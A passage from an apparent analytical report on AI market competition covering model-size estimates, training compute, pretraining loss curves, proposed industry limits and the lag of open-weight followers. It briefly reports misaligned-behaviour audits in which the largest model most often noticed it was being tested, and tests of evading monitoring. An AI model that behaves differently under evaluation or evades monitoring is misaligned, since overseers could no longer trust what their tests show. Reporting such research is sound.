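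They favour acting early, for example by promoting common technical standards that make switching easier and by scrutinising acquisitions. One of their reasons is that a developer with better internal models than its rivals can use them to improve its next model faster and pull further ahead, but this does not apply if models stay equal. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD agrees that openness to new entrants and easy switching matter, because the expected economic gains from AI depend on broad access to affordable tools.

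Beraja and Buera are more willing to wait. They argue that when success brings very large advantages, small firms enter mainly for the chance of becoming large, so a government can encourage entry today by promising to support small firms later if the industry becomes too concentrated. This works only if firms believe the promise, and Beraja and Buera acknowledge that a government may be tempted to break it if the necessary subsidies are very large. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that a little market power may be good, since the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few companies.

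### Competing without training a model

Open-weight models make it much cheaper to enter the market, so many more firms can afford to try. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* estimates that a server able to run a model with 70 billion parameters costs roughly $15,000 a month. That is $180,000 a year, compared with $500 million for the training run in the earlier example. The server cannot run the largest open models, and a new company still needs staff and customers.

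The possibility of entry can restrain prices even if few customers switch. Sheldon describes an older theory of "contestable" markets, in which firms that can enter and leave at no cost keep established sellers from charging too much. Critics objected that an established seller could cut its prices as soon as a rival entered, so rivals might never try. But with open-weight models, rivals are often already in the market. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek's open models have held down the prices of other Chinese models since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek.

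However, companies that host the same open model have almost identical products, so they compete on price, which leaves little profit. They may do better by adapting the model to a particular field or building a useful product around it. They also depend on another developer to train the next model. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising, and that its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A follower that relies on open models can lose its source of new ones if their developers start charging for them.

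## Whether frontier models have stopped growing

The idea that smaller developers will catch up once the largest models stop growing applies only if that growth stops. Frontier models' parameter counts fell after GPT-4, but outside estimates suggest that the largest models are now several times GPT-4's size.

### Growth and reversal

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was roughly ten times larger than GPT-3, although the usual figure of 1.8 trillion is an outside estimate. Erdil calculated in December 2024 that the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then if the trend had continued. Instead, the best models at the time were probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

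Published sizes show directly that some newer open-weight models are smaller than the original GPT-4. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both performed better than it overall on benchmarks. For closed models, Erdil had to infer size from speed and price, because a larger model takes more chips and more time to produce each token. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

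Erdil then modelled what it would cost to run GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. From this, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which suggested that it had about 400 billion parameters. The main weakness of the method is that nobody outside the companies knows their profit margins, so a high price could reflect a large markup rather than a large model.

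Erdil gives four reasons for the reversal:

- Demand for AI rose sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the cost of running models began to matter more. Developers responded by overtraining smaller models and distilling larger ones into them.
- The Chinchilla scaling law replaced an earlier one that had recommended far more parameters for a given training budget.
- Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, which makes cheap, fast tokens more valuable.
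- Developers began to spend compute on generating better training text, which raises training compute without adding parameters.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. Small models can also lose coherence over long texts or miss complex patterns, and extra reasoning may not fix this. Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that.

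The first forecast seems to have been right about the direction but too early for OpenAI. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was larger, but Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's other progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. Anthropic may have returned to larger models sooner, if current estimates of the size of its Opus 4 models are correct. The second forecast runs until 2028, and nothing so far contradicts it.

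### Estimates of today's largest models

Omdia gives the lowest estimate of recent growth, 5 per cent a year since 2021. Cyprus Mail reports that the firm contrasts this with more than hundredfold growth between 2019 and 2021. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to agents, which get part of their performance from software tools. These tools run on ordinary processors, so they replace some of the expensive computation a larger model would need.

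Growth of 5 per cent a year adds up to only 28 per cent over five years. If the largest model in 2021 had been the size of GPT-3, the largest in 2026 would have about 220 billion parameters, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion. Omdia's figure is therefore plausible only if the comparison starts from a model with at least 1.25 trillion. Such models existed in 2021. Google's Switch Transformer, an experimental mixture-of-experts model, had about 1.6 trillion total parameters, but it used few of them for each token and was far less capable than GPT-4. A comparison that starts there would miss most of the growth in the models people use.

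Li (2026) estimates the size of closed models from their answers to questions about obscure facts. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so if it answers without searching, it must have stored them in its parameters. Li compares the closed models with open-weight models of known size. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3 to 29 trillion.

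The range is wide because a model can know more obscure facts either by being larger or by being trained on more text about obscure subjects. A model that declines to answer when unsure may also appear smaller than one that guesses. Finally, the 9.7 trillion estimate extends the pattern far beyond DeepSeek V4 Pro, to six times that model's size.

Another approach is to look at chip memory, because a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Suppose a developer stores each parameter in half a byte and uses half the memory for parameters, leaving the rest for users' conversations. The system can then hold as many parameters as it has bytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for 640 billion parameters. A rack of 72 of the newer Blackwell chips has about 14 terabytes, enough for 14 trillion.

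Developers can spread a model across several systems, but this makes it slower. A busy system has to read nearly all the parameters from memory for each step, which usually produces one token, though some techniques produce several. Reading half of a Blackwell chip's memory takes about 12 milliseconds, so one rack can take about 80 steps a second, and two racks working in sequence about 40. GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, would have needed three H100 servers even with such compact storage, but it would fit easily into one newer rack. This helps explain why developers first moved away from models of that size and could later return to them.

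Memory sets only an upper limit. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about hardware and model sizes on the forum LessWrong, estimates actual sizes by adding assumptions about training compute, prices and profit margins. Nesov revised these estimates in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and about 120 training tokens for each:

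6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (78 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nesov assumes eight total parameters for every active one, so the total falls from 5.2 trillion to 3.6 trillion. One disclosed number reduced the compute estimate by a factor of four, which indicates how uncertain such estimates are. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶, a figure Nesov uses as an example, the same ratios would give it about 0.9 trillion active and 7 trillion total parameters.

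| Model | Year | Total parameters | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed by Meta |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | About 200 billion | Erdil, from speed and price |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 2025–26 | About 3.6 trillion | Nesov's assumptions about compute and prices |
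| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 3 to 29 trillion | Li, from knowledge of obscure facts |

Even the bottom of Li's range would mean that frontier models have grown by nearly 20 per cent a year since GPT-4, and the central estimate would mean about 75 per cent. Nesov uses quite different evidence and also estimates that the largest models are much larger than GPT-4. Frontier models are probably growing again, but much more slowly than between GPT-1 and GPT-4, when they grew more than sevenfold a year.

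### Training compute

Compute in the largest training runs has grown more steadily than the number of parameters. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI gives for frontier language models, the largest run would have grown from 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025 to about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

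Anthropic's best models evidently did not need that much compute. According to backslashN, the compute figure Anthropic disclosed covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's explanation, 机器之心 reports, is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. The developer with the largest training run may therefore not have the best model. However, Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps five times as much as Fable 5.

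Many followers are likely to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would pass that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It estimated the largest training run in each year by extrapolating trends in spending, chip prices and how long runs last. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. It did not count fine-tuned versions of the same base model separately.

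For competition, the number of models close to the largest run matters more than the number above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI also projects, under three sets of assumptions, how many models released each year will have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | Models released in 2030 within tenfold of the largest run |
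|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

The conservative scenario comes closest to a halt, because spending on the largest cluster levels off after the projects already under construction. It also has the fewest developers near the frontier, because Epoch AI assumes that disappointing progress would leave only one or two companies willing to keep spending at that level. That assumption is reasonable. If leaders stop increasing their spending because AI earns too little, investors may become even less willing to fund followers.

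The cost of the largest training run doesn't include experiments, so a company's total compute spending can keep rising even if its individual runs don't get larger.

### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss shows whether pretraining is still improving, though it does not reveal a model's size. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that progress from larger pretraining runs "may be hitting a wall". The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published suggest that any such wall was temporary.

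| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| – | – | – | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
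| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The first two OpenAI figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

Both companies also have unreleased models that are better than the ones they sell. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, before it released one at that level. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A follower that matches the best public model is therefore still behind the leader's best internal model.

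Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham place the turning point in OpenAI's curve in February 2026. They used the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models and excluded its unreleased model. The cause of the turn matters for the developers following OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. On this account, it could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had kept growing in the meantime. gw is not certain of this but considers it the leading explanation.

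Anthropic's figures give this some support. In percentage terms, which don't depend on the units, Anthropic's loss fell by about 7 per cent a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and its released models have since improved somewhat faster. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2 per cent a year until the turning point and by about 18 per cent a year afterwards. A breakthrough available to everyone should have bent both curves similarly. The comparison is less clear if it includes unreleased models, because Anthropic's best one raises its recent pace to about 17 per cent a year.

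If gw is right, a developer can fall behind in pretraining for two years and recover within months. Followers with fewer resources may not be able to do the same, since OpenAI had enormous computing power and a large research staff while it was behind.

Improvements in capability have not accelerated nearly as much as improvements in loss. METR researchers proposed a possible reason on 5 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text much better may not gain as much from long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

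The measurements also leave some doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also tested its models on a fairly small amount of its own code, and critics objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that this heavier training on code probably matters little, at least for open-weight models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together.

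Pretraining still appears to bring meaningful practical gains. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major new capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. If its loss kept falling at the recent rate, successors to its unreleased model would reach that range in early 2027.

### Why growth might stop again

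The cost of running models stopped their growth once and could do so again. Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and produce 10 to 20 tokens per second. Running it continuously would cost $108 to $216 an hour, about as much as hiring a skilled professional. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

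A ceiling of this kind would help followers match leaders in model size, but leaders could still train their models on far more text. They could also train a much larger model for internal use and distil it into one that customers can afford. And because the ceiling rises with each generation of chips, a developer that still depends on older servers would face a lower ceiling than one that can buy the newest racks.

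Scarce data would affect competition differently. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a model with 0.9 trillion active parameters needs about 55 trillion tokens. Extra compute is best used to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion, so fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies the text needed by 2.2 each year. After two years, a developer would need 275 trillion tokens.

A developer that ran out of text could still add parameters, but they would be less useful. With 0.9 trillion parameters and 55 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.035 and a data penalty of 0.058. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the parameter penalty, which is less than two fifths of the avoidable loss. This is only a rough guide, because the formula's constants come from much smaller, dense models. If every developer relied on the same public text, followers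 would approach the same limit as leaders and the gap would close. Leaders would stay ahead if they could add private data, such as records of how customers use their products, or produce better synthetic text.

Followers would gain most if larger models stopped being worth paying for. The leader's extra money would then buy little, and under Sutton's theory a growing market would have room for more firms. But followers would benefit this way only if returns were weak for everyone, not just for one company with technical trouble. Many observers in 2024 and 2025 interpreted a slowdown in pretraining as a general limit. A follower that planned on such a limit would have been unprepared when OpenAI and Anthropic began to improve quickly again.

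Shortages of electricity and chips would probably favour leaders, who could keep using the data centres they already own, while followers might be unable to afford the capacity they need. Epoch AI expects such shortages to slow the growth of spending after 2030 even in its median scenario. It lowered its spending assumptions because the training runs it first projected would have needed an unreasonable amount of power.

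### Agreed limits

Leading developers could also agree to stop. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Altman said he hoped the field would agree. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

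Anthropic has already taken a smaller step on its own. On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into security and alignment research, 机器之心 reports. Rivals could use the delay to catch up, but six weeks is short, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

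A limit on loss would give followers more time to catch up. Ivanov's figures for open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how long they would need. Suppose a leader has reached the limit and improves only through post-training, by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. A follower with a higher loss can still improve its pretraining as well, so it gains 13.3 points a year. If it starts 10 points behind, it catches up in about a year and a half, unless it reaches the limit first. Once both are at the limit, they can improve only through post-training, and the developer that is better at it moves ahead.

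Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could slow progress by at most half, with a plausible range from a quarter to almost two thirds. Even this estimate assumes that closed models behave like open ones. A leader that could no longer improve its pretraining would move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, so its progress there might speed up. Lorica notes another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train models. A leader that had saved up several such discoveries could quickly pull ahead again once the limit rose.

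A leader could also easily evade the limit, staying within it on paper while its real advantage grew. 机器之心 describes several ways a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining or training the model for an additional objective. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not choose models for their pretraining loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable.

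A common limit would also require companies to measure loss on the same text, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do now. Mowshowitz would accept separate measurements at first, because comparing a company's figures only with its own earlier ones still shows its rate of progress. That may be enough for tracking safety, but two developers with separate limits could not be sure they were stopping at the same level. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

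In a reply of 4 December, Kaplan accepts the aim of pacing development but rejects loss as the basis for a limit. One reason is that a pure loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is the shift toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. 机器之心 reports that in an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

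Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability is harder to disguise than loss, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it. A binding limit on capability would also help followers more than a limit on loss, because leaders could not get around it through better reinforcement learning. A follower that reached the limit would match the leaders on the chosen tests, and competition would move to price, speed and whatever the tests left out.

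Amodei has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a new internal model for their own capabilities research. This would slightly reduce the head start that Korinek and Vipra expect companies to gain from better internal models, without requiring them to train smaller models or release their best ones.

Competition law could make any such agreement difficult. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers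 a fair share of the benefit. Developers could argue that safety justifies a limit, but they would have to show that it went no further than necessary.

A limit that each company chose for itself would carry less legal risk than a signed agreement, though authorities can also act against informal coordination. Governments could avoid the problem by setting the limit in law. Whether followers benefited would then depend on the law's details, since requiring expensive safety tests at every level would add another fixed cost.

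## How far behind smaller developers are, and how they catch up

If leading developers stopped enlarging their models, the gain to smaller developers would depend on how far behind they are now and how much of their progress comes from copying. Estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to more than a year. Most of the evidence concerns developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. These companies publish parameter counts more often than training compute, so scale here means total parameters.

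### Votes on a public leaderboard

Users of the website LM Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen followed 422 models from 59 organisations on the site between March 2024 and September 2026. The study covered eight categories of question, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

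Scores at the top of the leaderboard have moved closer together. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the change is not simply a result of leading companies releasing several models each. A model 100 points behind gets about 36 per cent of the votes in a direct comparison with the leader.

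The researchers also tested whether new releases by 12 developers improved most where the developers had been weakest. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, after allowing for each developer's usual progress in a category and the general progress of each quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models. Some of it could have been luck, since a model rated too low by chance will probably be followed by one with a higher rating, but the researchers tested for this and found that such noise alone did not explain the pattern.

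Their theory gives a reason to expect catching up. Developers divide their investment among several capabilities in order to win more comparisons. Under certain conditions, a developer makes up at least a fraction β of its gap in each period, where

β = pμ/(M + pμ)

Here p is the minimum reward that competition gives for a small improvement, μ measures how much room a lagging developer has to improve relative to its gap with the leader, and M limits how quickly extra investment becomes more expensive. The gap closes completely if returns to investment also shrink toward zero, because the leader eventually almost stops improving.

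How far a follower catches up depends largely on whether the leader keeps improving. Suppose a follower closes 48 per cent of the gap with each release. If the leader doesn't improve, a gap of 100 points shrinks to 52 after one release and 27 after two. But if the leader gains 20 points between the follower's releases, the gap never closes and settles at about 42 points before each release.

Usage has also spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues matched the ratings with traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter, where the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the tokens, so customers there seem to want a model near the frontier, but not necessarily the best one. However, OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its software sometimes chooses the model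 for the customer.

Developers with similar ratings can have different strengths. Google's and Meta's models did relatively well in creative writing and relatively badly in coding and mathematics. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter.

Votes probably understate the gap on hard work. If both models answer an easy question well, the vote depends on style or chance. If this is true of 90 per cent of questions, and the leader wins nine times out of ten on the rest, it gets only 54 per cent of all votes. That is a lead of 28 points, compared with about 380 on the hard questions alone. LM Arena has a separate category for hard prompts, but it was only one of the eight. Voters are also unlikely to spend hours checking a long piece of code before voting.

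### The gap in months

On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The date when this trend line reached a follower's score shows how many months behind the follower is.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2 |
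| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | April 2026 | 142.5 | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.0 | 9 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 150.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 |

DeepSeek came very close to the frontier with R1, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The leaders then pulled away until the spring of 2026, when the gap began to narrow again. These figures are rough, since the uncertainty in K3's score alone would allow a lag of three to seven months.

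Smaller developers outside China, such as France's Mistral and America's Thinking Machines, do noticeably worse, though neither of these two faces American restrictions on buying chips. Money is evidently not enough either. Meta and xAI can afford far more computing power than Moonshot, but the models they released in August 2026 scored 155.2 and 156.2, slightly below Moonshot's K3, though within the margin of error.

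Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. They warn against using the same benchmarks for all three, because a benchmark is designed to distinguish between the models of its day and stops doing so once developers have improved enough that most models score near the top. For the early era, they used tests such as school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, which would be useless for comparing today's models.

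Using tests suited to each era, researchers found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. This is good news for followers, but three eras allow only two such comparisons. Matching an era's first model is also a lenient standard, because the leaders have usually released better models by then.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier at its release, roughly level with GPT-5. Based on DeepSeek's own results, the lag was about two months. CAISI also rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had about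 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, a much larger advantage than appears in the leaderboard votes.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But GLM-5.2 did far better on some tests than on others, as a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 shows.

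| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

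Both models score near the maximum on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which prevents developers from training on it or tuning their models to it. That may explain part of the large gap on PortBench, but the leader's advantage is proportionally even larger on ExploitBench, which is public. The difficulty of the tasks seems to matter at least as much as secrecy. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8.

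The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that K3 had cut China's lag, previously six to eight months, to "a matter of weeks". K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, on the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. But on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in early March, more than four months before K3 appeared. The lag is therefore weeks when counted from the newest leading model that a follower matches, but months when counted from the first model at that level. The longer figure better reflects how long customers had to wait for an open model of that quality.

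A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. A follower five points behind on Epoch AI's index is ten months behind if the frontier rises by 6 points a year, as it did among models without long reasoning, but about four months behind if it rises by 14. Followers can therefore seem to be catching up when the gap in scores has not changed.

A small percentage gap in scores can mean a much larger gap in errors. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. If a leader gets 90 per cent of answers right, a follower that scores 6 per cent lower gets about 85 per cent right and makes about one and a half times as many errors.

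For difficult work, the estimates from broad sets of tests are probably the most useful. They put the best open-weight models of mid-2026 roughly five to nine months behind the frontier, and most other small developers' models further back. Many users might not notice the difference on everyday questions.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Its Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is an unusual case of a follower's model approaching the size of a leader's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and each token uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 50 billion expert parameters, plus the parts of the network that every token passes through.

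Vladimir Nesov estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 3.6 trillion parameters, not much more than K3. The last of those models, Opus 4.8, scored 157.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as K3's 157.3. If Nesov is right, a follower that nearly matched a leader's model in size also nearly matched it in capability. But five weeks before K3's release, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which scored 162.5 and may be considerably larger.

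One pair of models, one of them of uncertain size, is too little evidence for a general rule, and other models show that size is a loose guide to capability. GLM-5.2 has less than half as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored almost three points higher. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between total parameters and scores among nine open-weight models. Size therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores, on a test that depends heavily on stored knowledge. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat three models with a trillion parameters or more, although it has only about half as many.

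Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's results depended heavily on the task. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), LM Arena's users ranked K3 first at building web interfaces, and the testing firm Vals AI placed it second overall, behind Fable 5 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents.

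Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Whether Moonshot had caught up therefore depended on whether a customer wanted to build a website or test a network's defences.

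Little is known about the hardware behind K3. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, inferred from Moonshot's disclosures that it involved export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed alternative supplier. But Moonshot's launch post mentions Nvidia's H200 and another company's chips only as the hardware for a test in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up programs. It does not say that Moonshot trained K3 on those chips. The US government has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence of how far a developer can get with restricted hardware.

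The leaders also kept improving their models. Anthropic released Opus 5, with a score of 161.6, eight days after K3, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2 while OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further post-training K3, and the new model scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* at the same size. DeepSeek did something similar with V4 Pro, whose August version scored 5.9 points higher than its April version on Epoch AI's index. Followers can evidently improve quickly without larger models, but over the same months OpenAI and Anthropic were improving their pretraining as well.

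### How followers catch up without the leaders' help

Much of the knowledge needed to build a good model is public. For example, in 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a way of saving memory when a model handles long texts. Moonshot AI's K3 uses a version of it in 24 of its 93 attention layers, according to *Kimi K3*, the technical description that accompanies the model. Moonshot combined it with its own methods, which other developers can now adopt.

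Moonshot estimates that changes to architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is close to the 2.8-fold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume for every developer. The estimate is the company's own, but it suggests that at least one follower has kept up with the average pace of algorithmic progress. Moonshot also scaled up, giving K3 almost three times as many parameters as K2.6.

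Other companies can also adapt K3 from its open weights, much as Moonshot did to make K3.1 Pro, but the model is too large for many of them. Moonshot's format uses half a byte per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than two servers with eight H100 chips each can hold, even before making room for users' conversations.

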